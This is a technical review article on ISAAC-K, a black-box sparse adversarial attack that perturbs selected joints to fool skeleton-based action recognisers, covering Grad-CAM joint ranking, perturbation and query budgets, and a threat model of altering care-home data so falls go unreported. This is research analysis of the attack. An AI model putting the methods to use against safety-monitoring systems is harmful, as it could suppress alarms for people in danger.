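# Black-box sparse adversarial attacks on skeleton-based action recognition: perturbing only key joints

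## Skeleton data, action recognisers and what an attacker can see

Skeleton-based action recognition identifies what a person is doing, such as drinking, waving or falling, from the positions of the body's joints over time. A neural network, called the recogniser, takes these positions as input instead of video. Joint positions need less storage and computation than video, do not depend on lighting or background, and reveal less about who the person is. Developers therefore use them in elderly care, surveillance and virtual reality.

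An adversarial attack on a recogniser makes small, deliberate changes to the joint positions until the network gives the wrong label. A dense attack may move every joint, while a sparse attack moves only a chosen subset, usually the key joints, which most influence the predicted label. A black-box attack works without access to the network's internals. Few attacks on skeletons are both sparse and black-box. *Bones of Contention* (Cao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes ISAAC-K, the most fully documented of these.

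### From camera to array

A skeleton can come from a depth camera, motion capture or pose estimation. A depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect measures the distance to the points in view, and its software estimates the joints from those distances. Motion capture typically tracks markers on the performer's body. Pose estimation finds the joints in ordinary video. The number of joints and dimensions can vary with the source. In *Spatial Temporal Graph Convolutional Networks for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, Yan, Xiong and Lin (2018) ran the same kind of network on skeletons with 18 two-dimensional joints from the pose estimator OpenPose and on skeletons with 25 three-dimensional joints from Kinect recordings.

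In every case the result is an array of T frames by N joints by D coordinates. Most of the field uses the 25-joint layout of *NTU RGB+D*, a dataset that Shahroudy, Liu and colleagues (2016) recorded with the second-generation Kinect. Five joints run up the middle of the body (base of the spine, middle of the spine, upper spine, neck, head). Each arm has six (shoulder, elbow, wrist, hand, hand tip, thumb) and each leg has four (hip, knee, ankle, foot). With three coordinates per joint, one frame holds 75 numbers. *SkateFormer* (Do and Kim, 2024) samples 64 frames from each recording, so a whole action by one person takes 4,800 numbers, compared with about 6.2 million for a single colour frame from the same Kinect.

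Many recognisers also use quantities computed from the joint positions. *NeuroPath* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists the four usual inputs: joint positions, bones (the difference between the joints at each end), joint motion (the change from the previous frame) and bone motion. Often a separate network processes each input, and the system averages their scores. On the larger NTU dataset, one graph network reached 84.91% accuracy from joints, 85.77% from bones and 88.73% from both. An attacker need not perturb each input separately, because moving a wrist in one frame also changes the bones that meet at the wrist and the motion into and out of that frame.

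### How a recogniser produces a label

A graph convolutional network treats the skeleton as a graph, with joints as nodes and bones as edges. Yan and colleagues built the first one for this task, ST-GCN, and added edges that link each joint to itself in the next frame. Every joint starts with its coordinates as its features. Within a frame, a layer replaces the features of joint i with a weighted sum over that joint and its neighbours one bone away:

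f_out(i) = Σ_j f_in(j) · w(l(j)) / Z(j)

Here l(j) is the group to which joint j belongs (joint i itself, neighbours nearer the body's centre, or the remaining neighbours), w holds the learned weights for each group, and Z(j) is the group's size. The same operation runs along time over a window of frames. In the version attacked in *Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* (Liu, Akhtar and Mian, 2019), nine such layers and a pooling step reduce the sequence to 256 numbers. A softmax function then turns scores into a probability for each action, and the most probable action is the label. Later networks learn which joints to connect instead of following the bones. The network in *Geometry-Constrained Dynamic Hypergraph Convolutional Network with Contrastive Score Refinement* (Ta Tran Nhat, Ye and Ban, 2026) learns hyperedges, each of which connects several joints. The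 paper still describes graph networks as the dominant approach.

In ST-GCN, information travels one bone per layer, which is awkward for an action like clapping because the hands are eight bones apart. A transformer can relate any two joints directly, however far apart they are. It treats each joint in each frame as an element and computes a query, a key and a value for it. The match between one element's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows in. After several layers, the network pools over joints and frames and scores each action. This takes a lot of computation, since two people with 24 joints each over 64 frames make 3,072 elements and about 9.4 million pairs. Do and Kim's network reduces the computation about 48-fold by computing attention only within groups of near or distant joints and near or distant frames. From joint positions alone, it reaches 92.6%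 on the smaller NTU dataset with unseen performers, against 90.6% for HD-GCN, a strong graph network. With all four inputs, its lead shrinks to half a percentage point, at 93.5% against 93.0%.

### The datasets

Four collections recur in the attack literature.

| Dataset | Equipment | Sequences | Actions | Performers | Camera views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU 60 | Kinect v2 | 56,880 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
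| NTU 120 | Kinect v2 | 114,480 | 120 | 106 | 155 |
| NW-UCLA | Kinect v1 | 1,475 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| HDM05 | Motion capture | 2,337 | 130 | 5 | – |

NTU 60, from Shahroudy and colleagues, has 40 classes of daily actions, 11 of two-person actions and nine related to health, such as staggering and falling down. In its cross-subject test, models train on 20 performers (40,320 sequences) and are tested on the other 20 (16,560 sequences). Its cross-view test holds out one of three cameras. *NTU RGB+D 120* (Liu, Shahroudy and colleagues, 2019) doubled the number of classes and kept the 25 joints per skeleton. The second standard test for this larger dataset uses even-numbered camera setups for training and odd-numbered ones for testing (*S3T-Former*, 2026). NW-UCLA (Northwestern-UCLA) is much smaller and has 20 joints per skeleton. Cao and colleagues count 1,494 sequences in it, though papers disagree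 slightly on the number.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Skeleton-based Action Recognition under Adversarial Attack*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) attacked recognisers on HDM05, a dataset from 2007. Cao and colleagues left HDM05 out because they considered it outdated, small and prone to artefacts. The published results for ISAAC-K therefore all use footage from Kinect cameras, represented as 25 or 20 joints in three dimensions or 17 joints in two.

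Recorded skeletons are also noisy. Wang and colleagues point out that tracking errors make a bone's length vary from frame to frame, although a real bone has a constant length. A small perturbation can therefore pass for sensor jitter. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quality-Preserving Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Skeleton-based Human Action Recognition* that noise in the datasets has led researchers to overlook how visible earlier attacks are, and that better sensors will expose those attacks.

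### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Here x is a skeleton sequence, y is its correct label and f is the victim model, the recogniser under attack. An adversarial example is a sequence x′ that stays close to x but that f labels wrongly. An untargeted attack succeeds when f gives any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only when f gives one particular label c, f(x′) = c. The difficulty of a targeted attack depends on the pair of actions. Wang and colleagues could turn "clapping over the head" into "raising two hands" with minimal visible change, but found it much harder to turn running into a squat without anyone noticing.

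Three common norms measure how close an adversarial example is to the original input. The l0 norm counts the coordinates that changed. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

Suppose an attacker shifts one wrist by 0.01 in each of its three coordinates through all 64 frames. The l0 norm is 192, the l2 norm about 0.14 and the l-infinity norm 0.01. If the attacker shifts all 25 joints by the same amount, the l0 norm rises to 4,800 and the l2 norm to about 0.69, while the l-infinity norm stays at 0.01. A limit on the l-infinity norm therefore does not make an attack sparse. A sparse attack needs a separate limit on the number of joints, usually stated as the joint sparsity rho = N_k / N, where N_k is the number of joints the attack may move and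 N is the total number of joints, so rho is 0.04 for the single wrist.

### Levels of access

A white-box attacker has the victim model's architecture and weights, and so can compute gradients. These give the direction and rate at which a small movement in each coordinate of each joint would change the model's scores. The attacker then searches by taking small steps along the gradient. Wang and colleagues allow at most 300 steps.

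Companies rarely publish the weights of commercial models, so white-box attacks are often confined to the laboratory. A transfer-based attack avoids the need for those weights. The attacker uses gradients to build the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and hopes that it also fools the victim model. Diao, Shao and colleagues (2021) object in *BASAR* that this cannot guarantee success because it depends heavily on the choice of surrogate.

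An attacker can instead query the victim model itself. Some systems return a score for every action, called a soft label, so the attacker can see the correct action's score fall as the perturbation improves. Diao and colleagues do not count this as a true black box. In their stricter hard-label setting, the attacker sees only the top label. Each query in an untargeted attack then shows only whether the label has changed, and until it does, the attacker cannot tell how close an attempt came. BASAR, which Diao and colleagues present as the first hard-label attack on skeleton recognisers, searches by random steps near the boundary between labels and moves all joints.

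ISAAC-K is also a hard-label attack, but it first uses a surrogate model to rank the joints by importance. After that, it uses only the victim model's predicted labels. The attacker therefore needs a recogniser that accepts the same skeleton format, which is easy to get for the NTU layout because public toolboxes supply trained ones.

A no-box attacker cannot query the victim model. ISAAC-N, a companion attack by Cao and colleagues, can run in this setting by replacing joints that are irrelevant to the action, such as the legs of a person who is drinking.

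Researchers label attacks inconsistently. Wang and colleagues call their transfer-based attack "black-box", whereas Cao and colleagues class such attacks as "gray-box". Black-box success rates in two papers may therefore refer to attackers with quite different capabilities.

### Why skeletons are not small images

Most attack methods began with images. An image has thousands of pixels, many of them redundant, so a slight change to some of them leaves the picture looking the same. A skeleton has fewer than 100 numbers per frame. Wang and colleagues conclude that this gives the attacker fewer directions to search and makes a small change to a single joint easy for a viewer to notice.

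The numbers also depend on one another. Liu, Akhtar and Mian list the constraints on an attacker: the number of joints is fixed, bones cannot stretch or vanish, and a limb moves as a chain, so the forearm and hand follow the elbow. Moving an elbow without moving the wrist changes the length of the forearm. Diao and colleagues call a pose on-manifold when it satisfies the bone-length and joint-angle limits of a real human body. They found that on-manifold adversarial examples are common, so a rule that rejects impossible poses would not catch every adversarial example.

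Changes to a joint's position over time are also hard to hide, because people are very good at reading body movement and small errors in position become large errors in acceleration. At 30 frames per second, displacing a joint by one centimetre in a single frame changes its acceleration in that frame by 18 metres per second squared, nearly twice the acceleration of gravity, and looks like a twitch on screen.

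Wang and colleagues, and later Diao and colleagues, conclude from this that sparse attacks on skeletons are a bad idea. They argue that changing individual joints or frames breaks the dynamics of the movement and is easy to notice, whereas a coordinated change to all joints can be larger and still go unnoticed. This objection is strongest against attacks on one joint or one frame, and weaker against ISAAC-K, which moves the same joints in every frame, including 18 of the 25 joints on the 25-joint skeleton.

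### Where the attacker stands

Cao and colleagues assume that a local device extracts the skeleton and uploads it to a cloud server, where the recogniser runs and returns a label through an app or programming interface. They place the attacker at one of two points in this system.

In the first position, the attacker intercepts the skeleton data at the cloud server and replaces it with an adversarial version. The motive would be to hide an emergency or a crime. In examples from elderly care and workplace monitoring, the recogniser classifies actions such as falling or sitting on the floor as "put the palms together" or "playing with phone/tablet", so no alarm goes off.

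An attacker in this position must be able to overwrite the data, which means defeating whatever protects the connection or having an insider's access. The attacker must also send trial sequences to the same model and read its outputs, while holding back the true recording so that the alarm doesn't sound before the search is finished. Someone with that much control could simply send an old recording of a person sitting quietly, so a subtle perturbation is worth the effort only where a human or another program might compare the skeleton with what really happened. A wrong label may also fail to prevent an alarm. NTU 60 has a class for staggering as well as one for falling down, and a care system would presumably react to either.

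In the second position, the attacker is the person being filmed. This person needs no access to the data or the network, and tries to confuse the recogniser by changing posture in ways that do not affect the action, such as crouching while drinking. But nobody can shift an elbow by a precise amount in each of 64 frames, and any change in posture must still be detectable after the camera records it and software extracts the joints. Cao and colleagues therefore match ISAAC-K to the interceptor and ISAAC-N to the person filmed. The fall example applies only to the interceptor, since someone who falls by accident is not trying to deceive the system.

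### The line of work up to ISAAC-K

The first attack on skeleton recognisers was CIASA (Constrained Iterative Attack for Skeleton Actions), which Liu, Akhtar and Mian published in 2019. It was a targeted white-box attack on ST-GCN. Cao and colleagues classify it as dense, but it had a localised mode that perturbed only a region such as the legs. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues published a white-box attack against recognisers that combine video and skeletons, which selected key frames and key joints. Two dense attacks followed in 2021. SMART, by Wang and colleagues, penalised unnatural acceleration and worked both white-box and through surrogate models, while BASAR needed only the top label. In 2022 Huang, Dai and Chien published a sparse white-box attack that selected highly dynamic joints, and they published another sparse attack in 2023. ISAAC-K, published in 2025, is both sparse and black-box,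 and Cao and colleagues' comparison lists no earlier attack that is both.

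## How the key joints are chosen

An attacker using ISAAC-K chooses the key joints by running the recording through the surrogate model, scoring every joint in every frame, and keeping the joints that rank highly in the most frames. Cao and colleagues argue that different recognisers learn partly similar features, so the joints that matter to one should also matter to another.

### Scoring the joints

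The surrogate is ST-GCN for the two NTU datasets and the transformer SkateFormer for NW-UCLA. The joint scores come from Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), a method first developed to show which parts of an image led a network to choose its label.

The last layers of a recogniser hold a stack of feature maps. Map k has one number, F_k(i), for each joint i in each frame. High values in one map may count towards "drinking", while high values in another count against it. Grad-CAM first works out how much each map counts:

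α_k = (1/N) Σ_i ∂y_c / ∂F_k(i)

Here N is the number of joints and y_c is the surrogate's score for action c, which in an untargeted attack would naturally be the correct action. Each derivative is the rate at which that score rises as the value of map k at joint i rises. The average of these derivatives, α_k, is the weight of map k. Each joint then gets an importance score:

S(i) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k · F_k(i) )

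ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a joint whose features count against the action scores nothing.

In each frame, the attacker ranks the joints by S(i) and selects the top N_k, which is 18 of 25 for three-dimensional NTU skeletons. The N_k joints selected in the most frames become the key joints for the whole recording. Cao and colleagues keep the same joints throughout because they consider this more practical in real attacks. They give no rule for ties, which could matter when N_k is large. For example, if only 15 joints in a frame score above zero, the formula does not determine which other three to select.

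A network like ST-GCN averages its last feature maps over joints and frames and then applies a single linear layer, so the derivative is the same for every joint. The sum inside the ReLU is then proportional to the joint's share of the action's score. CAM, an older method, reads the map weights directly from that linear layer and should rank the joints the same way as Grad-CAM. Pellano, Strümke and Ihlen (2024) found in *From Movements to Metrics* that the two methods ranked the joints identically on EfficientGCN, another graph network.

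The resulting maps often look sensible. *Constructing Stronger and Faster Baselines for Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2021) shows CAM results for EfficientGCN in which the active joints lie in the left arm for drinking, throwing and waving, in the left leg for kicking, and across the upper body for taking off a jacket. *Richly Activated Graph Convolutional Network for Robust Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (2020) had already used such maps in training, where the active joints of one part of the network guided what the next part learned.

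### A worked example

Suppose a skeleton has five joints, a recording has three frames, and the attacker may move two joints. The surrogate has two feature maps. In the first frame, the derivatives for map 1 are 0.6 at the head, 0.4 at the left hand, 0.8 at the right hand and 0.1 at each foot, so α_1 is 0.4. The derivatives for map 2 are −0.3 at the head, −0.1 at the left hand and −0.2 at each of the other three joints, so α_2 is −0.2.

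The right hand has the value 5 in map 1 and 1 in map 2. Its score is 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. The left foot has the values 1 and 3, which give 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, and ReLU turns this into zero. Suppose the same calculation for the other joints and frames gives these scores:

| Joint | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frames in the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Left hand | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1 |
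| Right hand | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3 |
| Left foot | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right foot | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

The key joints are the right hand and the head, and the attack may move both in all three frames. The left hand is not chosen, although it has the highest single score in the table and a higher total than the head (3.5 against 2.2). Counting frames ignores the size of the scores, so it favours joints that matter consistently over those that matter a lot but only briefly.

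### Agreement between frames

Using the same joints throughout makes sense only if the ranking changes little from frame to frame. Cao and colleagues checked this by running a pretrained ST-GCN on 100 recordings from NTU 60. They represented each frame's selection as a list of zeros and ones, with ones marking the selected joints, and computed the cosine similarity between lists from different frames. When two frames have the same number of selected joints, this similarity is the fraction of those joints they share. The average similarity was 0.9719.

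That number should be compared with chance, because two random selections overlap heavily when each contains most of the joints. Two random selections of k joints out of N share k²/N joints on average, which gives a cosine similarity of k/N. For 18 of 25 joints, that is 12.96 shared joints and a similarity of 0.72. The similarity cannot fall below 0.61, since two sets of 18 drawn from 25 must share at least 11. The chance level is about the same for the other skeletons that Cao and colleagues used (0.71 for 12 of 17 joints and 0.70 for 14 of 20), but it would be 0.20 for 5 of 25.

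Cao and colleagues do not state how many joints they selected in this test. If it was 18, two frames shared about 17.5 of them on average. The seven joints left out show the consistency more clearly, since two frames would agree on about 6.5 of them, a similarity of 0.93 compared with 0.28 by chance. The selection is therefore much steadier than chance, though the raw figure of 0.97 exaggerates the difference.

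Some of this steadiness comes from the network itself. ST-GCN combines nine neighbouring frames in each of its nine layers, so one time step in the last layer can draw on 73 frames or more. Neighbouring frames would therefore get similar scores even if the person's movement changed between them.

The layers also mix information across the body. A wrist is nine bones from the foot, so after nine layers the features at the wrist can include information from the foot. A high score at the wrist in the last layer therefore does not prove that the wrist's own coordinates produced it. Tempel, Groos and colleagues (2024), in *Choose Your Explanation*, compared Grad-CAM scores from different layers of a single graph network trained on NTU 60. Scores from the early layers had almost no correlation with those from the final attention layer (between −0.14 and 0.08), and scores from the layer just before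 the final one had a correlation of only 0.24. The choice of layer can change which joints count as key.

### Agreement between models

The attack also depends on the surrogate and the victim model relying on similar joints. Cao and colleagues extracted key joints from eight models on three-dimensional NTU 60 skeletons and compared them by cosine similarity. They report that the key joints were similar across models and that ST-GCN's agreed best with the others overall, which is one reason they chose it as the surrogate. Here too, two models with unrelated rankings would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.72 when 18 of 25 joints are selected.

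Other work suggests there may be less agreement when the selection is small. *GaitMixer* (2022) compares Grad-CAM maps from three networks that identify people by their walk. One relies on a few joints over long periods and uses points on the face, another relies on particular frames, and the third uses a wide range of joints but not the face. Identifying a walker is a different task from recognising an action, but the three networks relied on different parts of the same kind of input.

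ISAAC-K can tolerate some disagreement between the surrogate and the victim because it takes only the joint ranking from the surrogate. *TASAR* (Diao, Wu et al., 2024) reports that whole perturbations transfer only weakly in existing skeleton attacks. In ISAAC-K, a poor ranking only makes the search start with less useful joints, and the victim's own labels still guide it.

ISAAC-K does not always work best when the surrogate and victim are the same model. On three-dimensional NTU 60 skeletons, ST-GCN served as its own surrogate and took the fewest queries to fool, 20 on average, while the other seven models took between 27 and 75. On NW-UCLA, however, SkateFormer served as its own surrogate and took the most, about 50, compared with 23 to 32 for the other three. SkateFormer was also the hardest model to fool on NTU 60, so differences between victim models probably matter more than the match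 with the surrogate.

### Key joints against random joints

Cao and colleagues also ran ISAAC-K with different numbers of randomly chosen joints. These attacks often succeeded, but using Grad-CAM to choose the joints made the success rate rise faster as the number of queries grew. The main benefit of choosing joints carefully is therefore that the attack needs fewer queries.

The comparison with random joints is hardest to interpret at the size used in the main experiments. A random set of 18 joints contains 13 of the 18 key joints on average and always at least 11, so random selection should do fairly well even if the ranking is excellent. Smaller sets give a sharper test, since a random set of five shares only one joint on average with the top five. A comparison with the lowest-ranked joints would be even sharper, but Cao and colleagues do not report one. They report that ISAAC-K beats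 a version that moves every joint, but this could be because its search is smaller, so the random-joint comparison is better evidence for the ranking.

Research on explaining recognisers provides a separate check on whether changing the top-ranked joints changes the output most. For three NTU 60 actions, including picking something up and putting on a shoe, Tempel and colleagues disturbed up to ten joints and measured the drop in accuracy. Disturbing the joints ranked highest by Grad-CAM reduced accuracy more than disturbing random joints or those ranked highest by SHAP, which estimates each input's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without it. However, Tempel and colleagues disturbed the network's internal connections at each joint, which a black-box attacker cannot do, and left the coordinates unchanged. They also acknowledge that their test may favour Grad-CAM.

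Grad-CAM's ranking did less well when Pellano and colleagues moved the joints themselves. They shifted each chosen joint in a random direction, by the same amount in every frame, and recorded how much EfficientGCN's predicted probability changed. The shifts ranged from 2.5 centimetres, which is within the Kinect's normal tracking error, to 80 centimetres. For writing, the action the network most often misclassified, random joints changed the prediction more than Grad-CAM's top joints at every distance except 80 centimetres. For jumping up, which the network almost always classified correctly, there was no difference below five centimetres, and beyond that random joints seemed to have the larger effect.

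These results do not refute ISAAC-K's ranking. A constant shift leaves a joint's velocity, one of EfficientGCN's inputs, unchanged. Pellano and colleagues also moved joints in random directions, whereas an attack searches for a harmful one. Even so, a high Grad-CAM score does not necessarily mean that a joint's coordinates are easy to exploit. The score measures how much evidence for the action sits at the joint in a late layer, but it would be more useful to an attacker to know how fast that evidence disappears when the joint moves. The surrogate's gradients with respect to the coordinates would measure this directly, but Cao and colleagues do not test a ranking based on them.

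Joints that an explanation method ranks highly can have little effect on a model's output when perturbed. *Towards Biomarker Discovery for Early Cerebral Palsy Detection* (Pellano, Strümke and colleagues, 2025) studied a set of graph networks that estimate an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from five-second clips. It also ranked joints by counting, in this case the clips in which each joint scored highly. In the high-risk clips, Grad-CAM's top joints were in the head, neck and shoulders, and speeding them up or slowing them down had little effect. Speeding up all the other joints cut the estimated risk from about 0.89 to below 0.20, though part of this gap is due to the second group being much larger. In low-risk clips, a ranking by CAM worked as intended. Slowing its top joints, in the arms and right leg, raised the estimated risk from 0.02 to 0.20, while slowing all the others raised it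 only to about 0.05.

### Other ways to choose joints

One earlier sparse attack, by Kumar and colleagues, instead chose key frames and key joints using features inside the victim model, which requires white-box access.

The 2022 attack by Huang, Dai and Chien was also white-box. It used dynamic attention to choose joints, favouring those that move a lot. Cao and colleagues cite the same researchers' 2023 attack, aimed at virtual-reality applications, but leave it out of their comparison, so the comparison does not establish what access that attack needs.

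BASAR has no such selection step, since it moves every joint. Diao and colleagues set a weight for each joint by hand, which makes the random steps larger for some joints than for others. These weights need no surrogate, but they are the same for every action, such as kicking or drinking.

Cao and colleagues object to attention-based selection because the joints it picks often differ from those that most affect the label. To see why this can happen, suppose a recogniser decides between two actions by a weighted sum of joint positions, Σ_i a_i · x_i, and picks the first action when the sum is positive. Shifting joint i by δ_i changes the sum by a_i · δ_i, which depends on the weight and the shift but not on the joint's own movement during the recording. In a real network the weights vary with the input, but the effect of a small shift still depends on the gradient at that joint.

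A nearly motionless joint can matter more than a hand that swings widely, if the hand swings in much the same way in many actions. The head hardly moves while someone drinks, for example, but its distance from the hand may distinguish drinking from checking a watch. Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto (2021), in *Adversarial Bone Length Attack on Action Recognition*, found that the bones most susceptible to their attack were long ones near the base of the spine, which usually moves less than the hands. This may be partly because lengthening a bone near the base also displaces the joints beyond it.

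Movement can still be a useful guide, since many actions depend on the limbs that move. An attacker could rank joints by speed from the recording alone, which would take less computation than Grad-CAM and require no surrogate model. Cao and colleagues compare their ranking only with random joints and with all joints, so their objection to movement-based selection remains untested.

### Recordings with several actions

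Counting frames works best when a recording contains one action, as most NTU recordings do. Suppose instead that a person drinks for 40 frames and then kicks for 24, and that the attacker may move only four joints. If arm joints rank highest during the drinking and leg joints during the kicking, the attack selects the arm joints because they rank highest in more frames, so it never moves the leg joints, even while the person kicks.

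Cao and colleagues suggest dividing a long recording into segments with one action each and choosing key joints separately for each. They have not tested this. The attacker would have to find where one action ends and the next begins. The attacker would also have to smooth the change between segments, because a joint that is no longer selected would otherwise snap back to its true position.

The important joints can change even within a single action. In the activation maps for EfficientGCN, for example, no joint is active in the first two sampled frames of a kick. Tempel and colleagues warn that averaging importance over a whole recording can hide joints that matter only briefly, and they propose analysing shorter segments. Counting can also hide such joints, as it does with the left hand in the worked example. Shorter segments would catch them, but the selection would then change more often,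 and the movement could visibly jump at each change.

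## Perturbation budgets: how many joints, how far, how many queries

After choosing the key joints, an attacker using ISAAC-K searches for a way to move them that changes the victim model's label. A perturbation budget limits how many joints may move, how far each coordinate may move, and how many times the attacker may query the model. On three-dimensional NTU skeletons, Cao and colleagues allow 18 of 25 joints to move, a change of at most 0.4 in any coordinate, and 2,000 queries. An attack that cannot change the label within these limits counts as a failure, so the success rate depends on the budget and should be reported with it.

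### Why joints and distance need separate limits

The distance limit is an l-infinity limit, which restricts only how far each coordinate moves, while an l0 limit restricts only how many coordinates change. The table below shows whether three perturbations of a 25-joint skeleton over 64 frames meet a distance limit of 0.4 and an l0 limit of 3,456, the number of coordinates in 18 joints over all frames (18 × 3 × 64).

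| Perturbation | Coordinates changed | Largest change | Within the l0 limit? | Within the distance limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 joints move by 0.1 per coordinate | 4,800 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| One wrist moves by 2 per coordinate | 192 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 18 joints move by 0.4 per coordinate | 3,456 | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |

If the coordinates are in metres, the l0 limit alone would allow a wrist to be three and a half metres out of place. It does not fix the number of joints either. An attacker could use 192 changes to move one wrist in all 64 frames, or to move every joint in two frames with 42 changes left over. ISAAC-K avoids this by limiting the number of joints directly and using the same ones in every frame.

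Cao and colleagues chose the l-infinity norm partly because, at the same radius, it allows every perturbation that an l2 limit allows and many more. They argue that searching this larger space finds stronger adversarial examples, but much of the extra strength comes from the looser limit. Moving all 3,456 coordinates by 0.4 gives an l2 norm of about 23.5, whereas an l2 limit of 0.4 would let them all move by only 0.007 each.

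### How sparse ISAAC-K is

Cao and colleagues allow ISAAC-K to move 12 of the 17 joints in two-dimensional NTU skeletons, 18 of the 25 in three-dimensional ones and 14 of the 20 in NW-UCLA, which gives a joint sparsity, rho, of 0.71, 0.72 and 0.70. The attack can therefore move most of the joints. Eighteen are enough to cover both arms, the whole spine, the neck, the head and one hip. By comparison, Tanaka, Kera and Kawamoto cite an image attack that changes a single pixel out of hundreds or thousands.

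The number of joints that move may be higher still. ISAAC-K enforces its bone-length limit after moving the key joints, and this step can also move joints that are not key, such as a wrist that has to follow the elbow.

Leaving out seven joints reduces the number of coordinates the attacker has to search in a 64-frame sequence from 4,800 to 3,456. Cao and colleagues varied the number of key joints and found that too few lowered the success rate, while more increased the number of queries. They chose 12 and 18 for the NTU skeletons because these gave the best overall performance.

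A simplified recogniser shows why this happens. Suppose it gives the correct label as long as a score stays above zero, and the score for one recording is 3.6. The skeleton has three joints with one coordinate each. Moving a joint one unit in its harmful direction lowers the score by 5 for joint A, 3 for joint B and 1 for joint C. The attacker moves every permitted joint by the same distance but does not know which direction is harmful for each.

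| Joints moved | Distance needed | Possible combinations of directions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 2 |
| A and B | 0.45 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 0.40 | 8 |

With a distance limit of 0.5, moving A alone fails and moving A and B succeeds. Adding C reduces the distance only slightly but doubles the number of combinations to search. A real attacker has far too many combinations to try them all but faces the same trade-off. Cao and colleagues acknowledge one side of it, noting that an attack on fewer joints may have to move each of them slightly further.

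ISAAC-K outperformed the version that moves every joint, but Cao and colleagues' conclusion that sparse perturbations work better is too broad. In the simplified example, an attacker with unlimited queries would always do best by moving all the joints, so the advantage of leaving some out comes from having to search. ISAAC-K's search also starts by moving every permitted coordinate by the same amount, so the all-joints version cannot move an unhelpful joint less than the others. The comparison supports leaving out the least useful joints in this search, but it is weaker evidence against dense attacks that can move each joint by a different distance.

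The choice of 18 joints may not matter much. Cao and colleagues describe the differences between joint counts as insignificant and suggest that users choose according to their needs. If so, an attacker could perturb fewer joints by accepting a slightly lower success rate or a slightly slower attack. But the main results all come from attacks that move about 70% of the joints.

### What a distance of 0.4 means

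The distance limit is harder to interpret because Cao and colleagues give no unit for it. They write that skeleton data is commonly rescaled to the range from 0 to 1 before it is fed to a model, and their problem statement requires adversarial sequences to stay in that range. If the limit uses the same scale, 0.4 is 40% of a coordinate's full range.

The preprocessing of the models they attacked does not clearly fit this description. They took trained models from a public toolbox where it supplied them, and *PYSKL* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how that toolbox prepares its data. For three-dimensional skeletons, it moves the centre of the person in the first frame to the origin and rotates the skeleton so that the spine is parallel to the vertical axis. The paper mentions no rescaling for these skeletons. Centring also makes many coordinates negative, so the data cannot lie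 between 0 and 1 unless the attack adds a rescaling step. For two-dimensional skeletons, the toolbox does rescale the coordinates to a fixed range, "like [0, 1] or [-1, 1]".

Without rescaling, three-dimensional coordinates would keep the Kinect's own unit, which is the metre according to Microsoft's *CameraSpacePoint Structure*, a page of the developer documentation. The size of the limit then depends on which reading is correct:

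| Data | Assumed scale | Meaning of 0.4 in one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 3D | Metres | 40 cm |
| 3D | 0 to 1 covers a person 1.7 m tall | 68 cm |
| 2D | 0 to 1 covers a frame 1,920 pixels wide | 768 pixels |
| 2D | −1 to 1 covers a frame 1,920 pixels wide | 384 pixels |

All of these budgets are large. If the unit is the metre, a joint that moves the full 40 centimetres along each of the three axes ends up 69 centimetres from where it started. Even a 40-centimetre shift along one axis is 16 times the 2.5 centimetres that Pellano and colleagues treated as normal tracking error for a Kinect. A perturbation that used the whole budget on most joints could hardly pass for sensor noise.

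The limit is the largest change that still counts as a success, and successful attacks often seem to use much less. Cao and colleagues illustrate one example in which the largest change to any coordinate is 0.17. They also measured the change in joints' distances from the centre of the body, which averaged between 0.03 and 0.24 on three-dimensional NTU 60 skeletons, depending on the victim model. This measure misses movement around the centre, such as an arm swinging to one side at full stretch, but averages this low would be unlikely if most joints moved by the full 0.4.

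The missing unit also makes it harder to compare attacks on two- and three-dimensional skeletons. Cao and colleagues found two-dimensional skeletons easier to attack, which they attribute to the smaller number of joints. But if only the two-dimensional data are rescaled, the same limit of 0.4 allows a different amount of physical movement for each type of skeleton, which could explain part of the difference.

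Cao and colleagues chose the limit by running the attack with several values. The success rate rose steeply at first but increased little beyond 0.4. Above that value, artefacts became obvious and the average naturalness rating from human viewers fell below "neutral". The chosen limit is thus about the largest that viewers did not, on average, rate as unnatural. A stricter standard, such as requiring viewers to rate the movement as clearly natural, might have led to a smaller limit and a lower success rate.

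### The query cap

Cao and colleagues cap queries at 2,000 to imitate the limits of commercial recognition services, though they do not tie the number to any particular service. A provider might limit queries because each one uses computing time, and thousands from a single customer could slow the service for everyone else. A long run of nearly identical sequences from one account also suggests that someone may be probing the model. Only queries to the victim model count towards the cap, so ranking the joints on the surrogate uses none of it.

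The cap seems generous for ISAAC-K. In the untargeted tests, successful attacks took between 17 and 75 queries on average, depending on the dataset and the victim model. A cap of a few hundred might have given similar success rates, although a few searches could have run much longer than the average.

An attacker who has to hold back the recording of a fall during the search may run out of time before running out of queries. Suppose the service accepts one clip every two seconds, as it might when monitoring a room continuously. Twenty queries would then take 40 seconds, but 2,000 would take more than an hour, and someone would probably notice that the system had stopped reporting. Sending queries faster would shorten the delay but make the attack easier to spot.

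The distance limit also affects how many attacks succeed within the query cap. ISAAC-K searches for directions in which a short movement changes the label, and it succeeds once the distance falls within the limit. If the limit were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the attacker would have to find directions that need less movement, so some attacks would take more queries and others would reach the cap and fail.

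### Changing bone lengths instead of joint positions

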